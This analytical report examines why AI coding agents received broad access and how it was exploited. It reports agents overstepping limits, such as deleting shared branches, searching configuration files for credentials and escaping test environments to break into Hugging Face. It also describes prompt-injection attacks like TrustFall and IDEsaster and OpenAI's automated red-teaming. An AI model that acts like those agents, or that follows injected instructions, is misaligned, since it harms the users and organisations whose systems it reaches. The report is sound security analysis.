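A person briefed on the situation told Dotan that by July 2025 Nadella had spent a month treating victory over Cursor as a top priority and had put enormous pressure on the GitHub team. Microsoft had already given agent mode to every VS Code user in April, so pressure that began in June can't have caused that release. Competition may still have influenced it, since Cursor had been winning developers from Copilot for a year, but the strongest evidence that Microsoft's leadership was alarmed dates from after the main decision about access.

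The features GitHub announced in late 2025 included controls as well as new abilities. Agent HQ lets a company assign work to agents from several vendors and track them in one place. Microsoft's *GitHub Universe 2025* (2025) promoted GitHub's new products partly for their "enterprise-grade security". *GitHub Universe 2025*, by the analyst firm Forrester, lists branch controls and identity features in Agent HQ alongside the ability to run several agents in parallel. Microsoft also let VS Code users create custom agents with their own skills and MCP permissions. GitHub evidently kept building controls while racing to catch up, though letting an administrator limit which branches an agent can change does not fix a flaw in the agent on a developer's laptop.

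Parikh's concerns went beyond Copilot. The Information, citing two people who heard the remarks, reported that he had privately told deputies that GitHub might lose its core business of storing code, because developers who used integrated tools such as Cursor would stop uploading their work. GitHub brought in only about 1% of Microsoft's revenue, but it connected Microsoft's cloud business with a newer generation of application developers. He had good reason to worry. In the same week, The Information reported that Cursor was building Origin, the code name for a replacement for some of GitHub's main functions, with its own repositories, scheduled tests and security reviews.

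GitHub was also struggling to keep its service running. Traffic had grown 14-fold in a year as customers used their own AI tools to upload and edit code, mostly without paying GitHub more. The load contributed to a surge of outages, and Citi and Intel complained privately. Some customers were shopping around. The IT company NinjaOne, for example, said it was steering more engineers to Claude Code as Copilot's prices changed. Microsoft had considered buying Cursor in 2025 but held back over European competition law.

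Claude Code, a rival product, also became popular with Microsoft's own engineers after the company offered it to thousands of employees in December 2025. In May 2026 Rajesh Jha, who ran the division responsible for Windows and Office, told staff that most of their Claude Code licences would end by 30 June and that they should use GitHub's Copilot CLI instead. The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses* says that Copilot CLI had been less popular inside Microsoft and still lacked some of Claude Code's features, so the move put GitHub under pressure to catch up quickly.

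Jha's memo, quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft "Winding Down" Claude Code Use Internally*, also gave as a reason that Microsoft could shape Copilot CLI to suit its own code, working methods and "security expectations". Anthropic's models remained available through Copilot CLI, so Microsoft was replacing the harness rather than the model. That would be a sensible way to gain control over security, but it may also have been a convenient justification for cutting costs. The cut fell on the last day of the financial year, and people familiar with the decision told reporters that saving money was a major motive.

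### Suppliers that are also rivals

Cursor competes with companies whose models it needs. Dotan called Cursor's dependence on Anthropic a big vulnerability in July 2025, because Anthropic was by then selling its own coding agent. Microsoft is in a similar position, since Copilot relies on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft is developing its own models partly to reduce that reliance.

The risk became real after SpaceX bought Cursor. SpaceX announced in April 2026 that it had the right to buy the company, and in June it agreed to pay the $60 billion in shares (Nusca, 2026, *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*). The purchase closed on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would wind down its contract with Cursor. It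 proposed 12 November as the last day of access and said it would supply no future models in the meantime. Shah and Kalia confirmed the announcement for Reuters and noted that the contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of control.

OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI now belong to SpaceX. OpenAI also mentioned a "new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra, its next model.

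These are plausible reasons for ending a contract with anyone, but OpenAI also sells Codex, which competes with Cursor, and withdrawing its models made Cursor less attractive. The announcement doesn't show how much each motive counted. Anthropic had a similar commercial reason to leave but stayed. Its co-founder Tom Brown said the company would keep adding computing capacity for Claude in Cursor (Engadget, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*). The analyst firm IDC (2026) suggests that this decision may reflect how much Anthropic values SpaceX's computing capacity. Losing OpenAI's models probably had little immediate effect on Cursor, since OpenAI served only 5% of its customers, according to its chief executive, Michael Truell.

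The dispute matters for security review because a model supplier can be an outside check on a tool vendor. OpenAI said it normally uses custom contracts with large partners to ensure an integration "provides for safety at scale". A tool vendor that switches to its own model is no longer subject to such conditions. It also becomes solely responsible for testing how well the model resists prompt injection, a job its supplier used to share. Cursor was already moving this way when OpenAI withdrew. It had released a model called Grok 4.5 with SpaceX in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). IDC expects the withdrawal to give SpaceX a stronger incentive to make Grok compete directly with the leading coding models.

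A supplier's threat to leave is a crude check, though. OpenAI acted because the owner had changed, and did not complain in its announcement about how Cursor's agent handled commands or untrusted files. In Tsoy's model, a supplier may also underinvest in safety, which is another reason to doubt this check.

### Did rivalry shorten security review?

The reports about GitHub contain no direct evidence that competition reduced security, such as an internal message scheduling a launch before a security test was finished, or an engineer's account of managers overruling a warning because Cursor had just released the same feature. They describe executives who wanted better agents sooner, and staff who felt the pressure. A team can meet such a demand by hiring people, dropping other projects or testing less, and only the last of these would reduce security.

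Companies rarely publish how long they spent on a security review, so the lack of such information doesn't show whether competition shortened it. The next best evidence is whether vendors behaved as we would expect if competition drove their decisions.

If competition were the main reason for broad access, the vendors losing customers should have released the agents with the fewest restrictions. Copilot lost more than a quarter of its share in a year, yet its approval prompts and VS Code's folder-trust check are still on by default. Claude Code was gaining users fastest, and it has gone furthest in replacing prompts with an automatic classifier, though a classifier is still a control, so fewer prompts don't necessarily mean less protection. Cursor fits the prediction better, since it has lost share and ships with its folder-trust check turned off, but this supports the prediction only if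 Cursor chose that default in response to its losses.

Alternatively, Claude Code could have won users partly because it interrupted them less. In that case, competition would reward whichever vendor best satisfied developers, and its effects would be hard to distinguish from those of demand. Vendors should also be quick to copy a rival's looser defaults. Copilot has loosened its approval prompts since the preview, but a shared direction over more than a year is weak evidence of copying, because vendors that had each listened to their own users would have done the same.

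Cloud consoles are a better test of how much competition explains than code editors are, because console customers can't easily leave. AWS still gave its console assistant broad access in mid-2025. It had some reason to hurry, since it competes with Microsoft for new customers. But fear of quickly losing existing customers, which is plausible for a code editor, is a poor explanation for broad access in a console.

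### When competition favours caution

Security can also win customers. Willison (2024) quotes an earlier Menlo survey in which companies that had changed AI models gave security and safety as a reason slightly more often (46%) than price (44%) or performance (42%). The survey was done before coding agents became common, and executives may overstate their concern for security in surveys. Still, it suggests that a vendor with a bad reputation for security would lose business, at least among large buyers.

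Such buyers can reward only what they can see. A bank can check whether a product lets its administrators restrict an agent to certain branches or switch off MCP, but it can't easily find out how many weeks the vendor spent trying to break the agent, or which problems the vendor decided not to fix. Competition for these customers should therefore lead vendors to add more administrative controls, such as those in Agent HQ, but not necessarily to spend longer on review. The many developers who chose Claude Code over Copilot may have cared more about how well it wrote code than about security.

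JetBrains has responded to competition by supporting rivals' agents in its editors. Claude's agent, Codex, Copilot and the open-source OpenCode all work in their AI chat, and users can add dozens more through a shared protocol. JetBrains reports that 39% of Copilot users run it in JetBrains editors. A vendor that earns money from the editor can keep a developer who prefers another company's agent, so it has less need to rush out its own. GitHub took a similar approach with Agent HQ. A GitHub executive told Sources, in *Microsoft's agent platform play*, that the aim was to keep GitHub "the home where development happens", whichever AI tools developers chose.

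Hosting other companies' agents is some evidence against a desperate race between agents, but the host is still competing for a place in developers' workflows. Hosting may also spread security risk, because the host's customers depend on the security review of every company whose agent they install, and the host has a commercial reason to offer as many agents as it can.

Vendors have sometimes accepted delays. Engadget reported that OpenAI slowed the development of Astra in 2026 over cybersecurity concerns, after its agents escaped test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was well behind Anthropic in coding at the time, so it had a lot to lose by waiting. Because it acted after an embarrassing failure, the decision is better evidence that a serious incident can outweigh competition than that vendors look for problems early.

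In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had paused general release of new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. This is hard to reconcile with the view that competition always forces vendors to release as soon as they can.

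The pause fits the sequence that Anderson and Moore described, in which vendors turn to security once they have established their market position. By September 2026, Anthropic had 55% of company spending on direct access to AI models, by Menlo's estimate, and the most widely used coding agent. It could therefore wait with less risk to its position than Cursor or Google. A similar pause that no incident had prompted, by a vendor that was losing customers, would be much stronger evidence against the competition explanation.

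The pause also concerns a different danger. Misuse filters are meant to stop people from using a model to do harm, such as breaking into someone else's computers. They don't determine which files Claude Code can read on a developer's laptop, or whether it follows an instruction hidden in one of them. A company can hold back its next model for months without reducing the access of the agent it already sells, and competition gives it little reason to reduce that access as long as developers are happy with it.

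## Did users ask for broad access?

Competition can push a vendor to release an agent quickly, but it rewards broad access only if developers like the result. Developers clearly want agents and dislike interruptions, but it is much less certain that they want agents that can reach everything on their machines. A vendor could satisfy some of these wishes without the others, because how much an agent can access and how often it asks for approval are separate choices. For example, an agent confined to one folder could work all day without asking for approval.

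### Demand for agents

JetBrains found that 90% of professional developers used an agent at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and that 68% used one daily. Anthropic says Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Developers also let agents write much of their code. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, the same respondents estimated that agents had written, on average, about 47% of the code they had produced for work in the previous month. They estimated that they had written about 38% themselves with some AI assistance and 27% entirely by hand. The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents chose ranges rather than exact figures.

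Developers vary widely around these averages. About 22% rely on agents for more than 80% of their code, while JetBrains classes 23% as manual coders, who write about three-quarters of their code without AI. Heavy reliance on agents is about twice as common in China, Japan and South Korea as in Europe. Even among developers who mainly use Claude Code, only 32% rely on agents for more than 80% of their code. A vendor that sets its defaults for the heaviest users is therefore setting them for a minority of its customers.

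High use is imperfect evidence of demand, since some developers presumably use agents because their employers expect it. It is even weaker evidence that developers want agents with broad access. JetBrains counted remote agents, which run on a vendor's servers, together with those that run on the developer's own machine, so some of the 90% may use only agents that can't access their laptops.

### Demand for access

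Users' settings give some indication of how much access they will grant. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line tool had written a rule that let some terminal commands run without approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node script, which Anthropic considers essentially the same as allowing every command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

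But a developer who writes a rule like this may only want to stop the approval prompts. In a Python project, an agent runs Python constantly, and the easiest way to avoid approving each run is to allow every Python command. The agent can then do anything a Python program can do, even if the developer only wanted it to run the tests.

Users can also object to what an agent does with access they have given it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases adapted from the company's internal incident log. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent hit a login error and searched configuration files for other credentials it could use. Both agents were pursuing the user's goal,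 but neither user had asked for the access the agent used.

The best argument that developers want broad access is that narrow access takes work to set up. Claude Code has a sandbox, but Anthropic calls it high-maintenance because users must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. A developer whose tests depend on a database and a package server may well prefer an agent that works immediately. That preference is real, but it might change if vendors made narrow access easier to configure.

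Vendors can also cut interruptions while reducing access. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic suspends the user's broadest rules until the user leaves this mode, because those rules would let commands skip the classifier. In October 2026, Anthropic also added a setting that stops the agent's file-editing tools from writing outside the working folders in any mode. The wish for fewer prompts therefore can't by itself explain why agents inherit so much of the user's access.

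### Demand for fewer interruptions

There is far more evidence that developers dislike approval prompts. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of them, and by August the figure was 97%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers a study Anthropic published in February. The article reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users granted more autonomy as they gained experience.

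Many users have turned off permission prompts instead of accepting each one. According to Anthropic's August figures, 62% had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a terminal command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

Some users complain directly about approval requests. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex playwright mcp needs approvals in latest update*, a user who had given Codex full access asked how to stop it from requesting approval to use a browser tool, which it had recently started doing. OpenAI replied that additional checks on the tool might be responsible and recommended updating Codex. A Cursor user filed a bug report, *Enter key does not accept MCP tool call approval requests*, because a single keypress no longer approved an agent's use of an outside tool. Both users treated approval as an obstacle. Two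 threads are too few to establish how common the complaint is, but they are consistent with the approval figures.

### Why repeated prompts lose their value

The security newsletter Resilient Cyber, in *The human in the loop illusion*, took the 93% figure as an admission that human approval wasn't working as a safety control. The figure alone can't show that, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless, and a developer who read every prompt carefully would also approve nearly all of them.

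Anthropic's August article has better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each harmless prompt gives a person more reason to expect that the next will be harmless too, while reading it still takes time. Fatigue can't be the whole problem, since even early in a session the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Some may not have understood the command, and others may never have read it.

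By a rough calculation, this gives a developer little protection. Suppose an agent shows 100 prompts a day, each takes five seconds to read, and one in a thousand is dangerous. These numbers are invented. Over 74 working days, a developer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands would spend about ten hours on prompts, stop about one dangerous command, and approve about six others. Even a developer who cares about security could reasonably consider this a poor use of ten hours.

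The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. Developers may be more careful with their own files. Real users can be attentive when a question seems worth their time. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. Plans appear less often and concern something the developer has an opinion about. Vendors could therefore ask fewer, more important questions instead of choosing between constant prompts and none.

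### What Anthropic did about the prompts

Anthropic launched auto mode as a preview in March 2026. *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the company introduced it because users couldn't "kick off a large task and walk away" while the agent kept asking for approval. In August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for individual subscribers and small teams. The change met a demand for convenience and also suited Anthropic, which earns more when agents do more work.

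Anthropic defends the change mainly on safety grounds. In the tester study, its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. If developers review prompts as badly as those testers did, they are safer without the prompts.

Anthropic said that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. In September, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, said that Anthropic was putting a lot of faith in auto mode to protect users from prompt injection.

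Anthropic has also cut back prompts soon after introducing them. On 3 November 2026, it added a check to Claude Code that asked the user before a command or web request sent their account email address over the network. Six days later, it narrowed the check to one kind of terminal command, which Claude Code now refuses without asking. According to the release notes, other commands and scheduled runs "no longer stop at its prompt". Anthropic didn't cite complaints there, but auto mode was meant to solve this same problem of unattended tasks stopping to ask questions.

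### TrustFall and the shorter trust dialog

A vendor can also reduce friction by telling the user less. Claude Code's folder-trust dialog used to warn that a project could run code through MCP servers defined in its files. The developer could trust everything, trust the folder with its MCP servers disabled, or refuse. In version 2.1, Anthropic replaced this with a "quick safety check" that asks whether the developer created the project or trusts it. The new dialog says that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files in the folder. It doesn't mention MCP or offer a way to decline the servers while trusting the rest.

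In May 2026, the security company Adversa AI published *TrustFall*, which describes how an attacker could exploit this. A hostile project can define an MCP server and approve it in advance, so the server starts once the developer trusts the folder. The server then runs as an ordinary program with the developer's full permissions, including access to files outside the project.

Adversa found the same behaviour in three other command-line agents. In all four, the preselected answer is to trust the folder, so the developer can accept with a single keypress. The tools differ in what the developer can learn from the dialog before accepting.

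| Tool | Vendor | Warning about MCP servers | Servers listed by name | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Google | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Anysphere | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | GitHub | No | No | Trust |

Gemini CLI's dialog shows the most information without an extra keypress. Google also makes it easier to refuse, because a developer who doesn't trust a folder can still get some help from the agent. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, Gemini CLI won't connect to any MCP server in an untrusted folder and needs approval before running any tool. Anthropic's old dialog offered a similar compromise. Microsoft relies more on the developer's own knowledge. Its *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises people to review a project's MCP settings before trusting the project, because that trust extends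 to the settings.

Anthropic reviewed Adversa's report and declined it as outside its threat model. In its view, a developer who trusts a folder consents to the project's whole configuration, including its MCP servers. Anthropic had earlier fixed a flaw that let servers start before the developer answered the trust dialog, because the developer had not yet consented. It considers a server that starts after consent to be working as designed.

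Adversa accepts that Anthropic can draw the boundary there, but argues that the dialog doesn't give users the information they need to consent. A reasonable person would take "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code inside it, and wouldn't expect a program to start and read files elsewhere on the machine. Adversa also points out that Claude Code shows a red warning, with refusal preselected, when a project tries to turn off permission checks. Anthropic replied that the two settings work on different surfaces, and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence on one of them.

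An older advisory supports Adversa's view that wording matters. Vulners' *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* describes an earlier dialog that asked whether the user trusted the files in a folder. The advisory treated the dialog as a vulnerability because it didn't properly explain that accepting would let Claude Code execute those files without further confirmation. The current dialog mentions executing files, which addresses that complaint, but it leaves out the MCP servers. That omission could plausibly make users' consent defective for the same reason.

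Restoring the old warning might not protect many people, because few testers noticed a clearly dangerous command. Adversa proposes a separate dialog for MCP servers with refusal preselected, which would help even people who don't read it. But it would add an interruption to every new project that uses MCP servers, and the great majority of those projects are harmless.

There is no good evidence that Anthropic shortened the dialog because users complained. Neither Adversa nor Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* gives a reason for the change, and Anthropic did not respond to Help Net Security's request for comment. VentureBeat's *Claude Code 2.1.0 arrives with smoother workflows and smarter agents* presents the release's clearer permission prompts as a way to reduce mistakes and speed up decisions. That fits a general effort to reduce friction,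 but it doesn't explain why Anthropic removed the option to decline MCP servers. Even if no users complained, a designer could have made the same change because they thought nobody read the old warning.

By November 2026, Anthropic's documentation described a separate approval prompt for MCP servers that a project defines. Claude Code ignores approvals stored in the project itself until the user trusts the folder, which suggests that a trusted project can approve its own servers. When Claude Code runs without a person present, it loads the servers without an approval prompt.

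### Developers who wanted less AI

Some developers have asked vendors for a way to avoid AI features. In September 2025, the technology news site The Register reported that the most popular discussion in GitHub's community forum over the previous year was a request to block Copilot from creating issues (bug reports) and pull requests (proposed changes to a project). The second most popular was about users being unable to turn off Copilot's code reviews. People who run open-source projects had particular reason to object, because they have to deal with whatever other people's AI tools submit.

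Editor makers have responded by adding off switches. In 2025, Microsoft added a setting to VS Code that disables and hides its built-in AI features, and the editor Zed added a similar one. Both vendors left AI features on by default. An off switch does little for a developer who wants an agent with less access. In a Cursor forum thread from late 2025, *Disallow MCP server on cursor-agent results in terminal error logged*, a user reported getting a long error message after starting the command-line agent without approving an MCP server. The user wanted the agent to continue quietly without the server, and Cursor agreed that the output should be cleaner.

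Surveys also suggest that many people who use AI tools don't trust them. In Stack Overflow's 2025 Developer Survey, 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools' output and 33% trusted it, even though 84% used the tools or planned to. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these percentages may have changed.

A developer who distrusts an agent's code doesn't necessarily want to restrict the agent's access. An agent that can run the tests can find and fix some of its own mistakes, so a developer who doubts its accuracy may have more reason to let it run commands. The survey's question about accuracy also doesn't measure how much developers worry about damage they can't undo.

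### Developers and their employers

The person who chooses an agent's settings often won't bear most of any damage it causes. A developer who turns off approval prompts finishes work sooner. If the agent then leaks customer data, the developer's employer has to deal with the customers, and perhaps with regulators.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes one company where engineers hated "babysitting approval prompts", but skipping permission checks was too dangerous to allow for security and legal reasons. An engineer called Kai built a prototype that sent sensitive actions to a person for review, then dropped it when auto mode arrived. He now uses auto mode for all his coding, often in three or four sessions at once. But he goes back to approving actions himself when the agent reviews other people's code, where a mistake would affect his colleagues.

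Employers gain from faster work too. Anthropic reports that at business customers that adopted auto mode, employees who use it complete about 25% more pull requests. Those employees may already have been more productive, so auto mode may not explain the whole difference. Garner Health, a health company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. The payroll company Gusto adopted it partly because engineers who were tired of approving actions were bypassing the checks entirely, so the realistic alternative there was an agent with no checks.

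If demand drives vendors' decisions, they should offer stricter defaults to more cautious buyers. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for individual subscribers and small teams but kept it optional for Enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review it. Anthropic planned to extend the default to Enterprise within about a month, though in October it was still promising to email administrators before the change reached them. Administrators can turn auto mode off.

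According to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*, anyone running Claude Code can connect any MCP server by default. Administrators can restrict this by approving a fixed list of servers or disabling MCP completely. On the machines they manage, they can also stop projects from approving their own servers, which closes the gap that Adversa described.

Few companies seem to use these controls. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that he hadn't often seen the secure configuration in practice and that the settings were hard to understand. Adversa sells security for AI systems, so it has a reason to stress customers' mistakes, but Anthropic's figures on bypassed checks also suggest that many users work with little restriction. A small company may have no one whose job is to find these settings. Its developers then use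 the defaults that suit an individual, even if their computers store passwords to other people's data.

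## Did vendors miss the risks, or could they not remove them?

A small company that uses an agent's default settings relies on the vendor's judgement of what is safe. The vendor may have overlooked a danger, or recognised it but been unable to remove it. Once someone points out an overlooked flaw, the vendor should fix it, but a flaw that nobody can remove should persist in every product even after vendors learn of it.

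### Harmless features that became dangerous

In December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, the result of six months of work on AI coding tools. He found more than 30 flaws in over ten products, including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed and JetBrains' Junie. According to The Hacker News, 24 of the flaws have CVEs, and the same kinds of attack worked on every AI IDE he tested.

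The attacks have three parts. First, the attacker uses prompt injection to put text where the agent will read it. The agent then takes an action that doesn't need the user's approval, such as editing a project file. Finally, the edited file triggers an editor feature that has worked as intended for years.

One group of flaws involves the checks that editors run on data files. An editor may contact a web address given in a file to find out what format the file should have. This is harmless when the developer chose the address, but an agent influenced by an attacker can choose the address instead, and the editor's request can then carry private data to the attacker. Two other groups involve configuration files that can determine which programs the editor runs.

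These features were safe only because the person controlling them had good judgement. A developer who found a strange instruction in a source file would not respond by changing the editor's settings, but an agent might. This can happen without a coding error in either the old feature or the agent, because the danger arises only when the two work together.

Marzouk told The Hacker News that vendors "effectively ignore the base software (IDE) in their threat model" and assume that its features are safe because they have existed for years. On this account vendors missed the risks, but Marzouk inferred it from the flaws, without access to the vendors' internal reviews, and it doesn't fit Microsoft well. VS Code had its folder-trust check years before it had agents, because Microsoft already knew that a hostile project's settings could run code. Microsoft seems to have missed a narrower risk,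 that an agent can change the files after the developer has opened the folder and decided to trust it.

Marzouk did all this from outside the companies. Vendors had the source code and far more staff, so they could probably have found at least some of the flaws first. If they missed them, it was partly because they hadn't looked hard enough, and their incentives may explain why.

Vendors also could have stopped many of the attacks without solving prompt injection. The two groups involving configuration files depended on the agent being able to edit project files without approval, which The Hacker News describes as the default. A vendor could have kept that default for ordinary code and required approval for the few files that control the editor.

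### Did agent-first products do better?

The flaws also affected products built around an agent, which suggests that adding agents to old software does not fully explain them. The Hacker News lists Roo Code, an agent that developers install in VS Code, among the products affected by the three groups of flaws.

| Editor feature involved | Agents added to an existing editor | Agent-first products |
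|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks on data files | Copilot, Junie, Roo Code | Claude Code, Cursor, Kiro |
| Editor settings | Copilot, Roo Code, Zed | Claude Code, Cursor |
| Workspace configuration | Copilot, Roo Code | Cursor |

Cursor appears in every row, as Copilot does, but this is weak evidence against the old-software theory because Cursor and Kiro inherited VS Code's features. Claude Code doesn't need an editor, but these flaws affect it only when a developer uses it alongside one, because the editor carries out the last step.

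Flaws that don't involve an editor are a better test. The Hacker News also describes one in OpenAI's command-line agent, Codex CLI, which started programs listed in a project's MCP settings without asking the user. The TrustFall research found a related weakness in four command-line agents. MCP settings were created for AI tools, so no engineer could have overlooked them as something left over from before agents. People designing new agent features also trusted project files too much.

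Google's Antigravity, launched on 18 November 2025, handled folder trust worse than some older products. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) compares it with VS Code, where a developer who declines to trust a folder can still do most ordinary editing. In Antigravity, the agent never finished loading if the developer declined, so the product's main features were unavailable. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, argues that trust had become a requirement for using the product instead of a deliberate decision.

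Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reported that Antigravity had no approval step for MCP tools. Copilot had recently begun showing developers what an MCP tool returned and letting them decide whether to pass it to the model. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, who wrote the report, considered Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Codex and Google's own Gemini CLI more mature than Antigravity. His list includes both agents added to existing tools and agent-first products, all of which have a longer history of reported and repaired flaws than Antigravity.

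Antigravity also has a stricter Secure Mode. CyberScoop reports that the security company Pillar Security found a way around it, and that Google patched the flaw in February 2026 and paid a reward. Building Antigravity around an agent from the start evidently didn't let Google avoid the usual process of finding and fixing flaws.

### What AWS and Anthropic knew

On 7 October 2025, AWS published bulletin AWS-2025-019 about flaws that outside researchers had found in Amazon Q and Kiro. Amazon Q let its agent run several commands without confirmation to search files, display text and test network connections. Injected text could make the agent use some of them to do harm. AWS began requiring confirmation for one set of these commands on 17 July and for another on 29 July.

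By then, AWS clearly understood that confirmation was a useful safeguard for an agent, but it had misjudged which commands were harmless enough to run without it. AWS did miss a risk, but that was a smaller mistake than failing to foresee that an agent could be manipulated. The bulletin links each fix to a separate published finding, so the second fix may also mean that AWS was adding commands to its list as researchers reported them.

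Kiro's flaw let injected text change its settings and so run code in both Supervised and Autopilot modes. On 1 August, AWS added confirmation only in Supervised mode, and its bulletin lists no equivalent fix for Autopilot. Whatever AWS knew when it released Kiro, by then it had decided to accept the remaining risk in Autopilot. In the bulletin, AWS asks customers to adopt controls suited to their own environments and refers them to its shared responsibility model, which divides security duties between AWS and its customers.

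AWS also thanks Marzouk, under the name MaccariTA, for his help with these issues, so it must have known about some of what he published in December before he published it.

Anthropic responded to the IDEsaster flaws in Claude Code with a security warning, according to The Hacker News. Because the warning followed a researcher's report, it doesn't show whether Anthropic already knew of the danger. But once a vendor has warned users about a behaviour and left it in place, a missed risk can no longer explain why the behaviour remains.

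Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code acknowledges that "no system is completely immune to all attacks" and recommends using virtual machines to run scripts, especially when the agent works with outside web services. This advice implies that Anthropic does not consider its approval system enough.

### What Google knew about Antigravity

Google's public list of known issues for Antigravity had two entries. In the first, Google warned that instructions hidden in source code or other material could lead the agent to leak data from the user's computer. Google wrote of the agent, "While it is cautious in accessing sensitive files, there's no enforcement." In the second, Google warned that untrusted material could lead the agent to run commands if the user let some or all commands run automatically. Google asked researchers to report any case in which this happened with automatic execution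 turned off.

Google didn't pay rewards for reports of these issues. When it rejected Mindgard's report on 21 November, it said it already knew about the problem and that only first reports qualified. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) also describes the listed issues as ineligible for rewards and notes that Google was working to fix them.

Google knew about the risks on its list within three days of the launch, because the list existed by 21 November at the latest. But it may have missed them before the launch, since Rehberger says that Google started the list only after researchers began reporting problems on launch day.

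The warnings inside Antigravity are better evidence, because Google could hardly have written them without knowing about prompt injection. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* shows that users saw a notice about data theft when they first opened the product. The folder-trust dialog, which Mindgard quotes, warned that a file's contents might cause the agent to take unsafe actions, which could lead to stolen or lost data.

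Some of the specific flaws were public too. Rehberger says Antigravity is based on the code of Windsurf, an editor whose technology Google had licensed for $2.4 billion. He had reported several of the same flaws to Windsurf in May 2025 and published write-ups that August. Google may never have seen the private reports, but anyone could read the write-ups. Rehberger's first report that Gemini follows invisible text dates from when Google's chatbot was still called Bard.

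He guessed that Antigravity's launch had caught Google's security team "a bit off guard". If he was right, some people at Google knew about the risks while others decided when to launch. A company can then miss risks during review that its own specialists could have described, and a tight launch schedule makes this more likely.

The known-issues list also made it harder to tell a hard problem from an ordinary bug. Mindgard had found that a hostile project could alter Antigravity's global settings so that the attacker's code would run every time the program started. The attack worked even under the strictest settings, including one meant to stop the agent from accessing files outside the project. Google first closed the report as intended behaviour, then reopened it the same day after Mindgard objected. On 25 November, it broadened the wording of the list's data-theft entry and, after Mindgard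 published its findings, passed the report to the product team.

Nobody knows how to make an agent immune to hostile text, but making a setting work as labeled is routine engineering. Rehberger similarly described the flaws he found as relatively simple to fix.

The list may also have kept useful information from Google. PromptArmor published its attack without first reporting it privately, because Google had already said it knew about such risks. If a vendor offers no reward for a broad category of risk, researchers have less reason to report a new, fixable example.

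### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Databases once had a similar weakness. A visitor could type a command into a web form meant for a name or address, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats what a visitor types as a command. Nobody has found an equivalent that works for language models and keeps a general-purpose agent useful.

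A coding agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds in files. If a project's documentation includes build instructions, the developer wants the agent to follow them. Many projects also contain rules files written for agents. Mindgard objected when Google called Mindgard's finding a prompt injection, because Antigravity was designed to obey such rules and had done so. Ignoring every instruction in a project would make an agent safer but much less helpful. To follow only the legitimate ones, the agent has to judge what the user would want, and an attacker can try to deceive it.

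OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how hard it is to remove this weakness through training. It concerns an agent that operates a web browser, but a coding agent that reads web pages faces the same problem. OpenAI trained a second model to attack the agent. The attacking model proposed hostile text, a simulator showed how the agent would reason and act in response, and the attacking model revised the text before trying again. OpenAI rewarded successful attacks in training, so the attacking model improved.

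This automated attacker found methods that OpenAI's human testers had not. In one demonstration, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the new attacks and released the improved version to all Atlas users. But OpenAI still concluded that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the problem made firm guarantees difficult.

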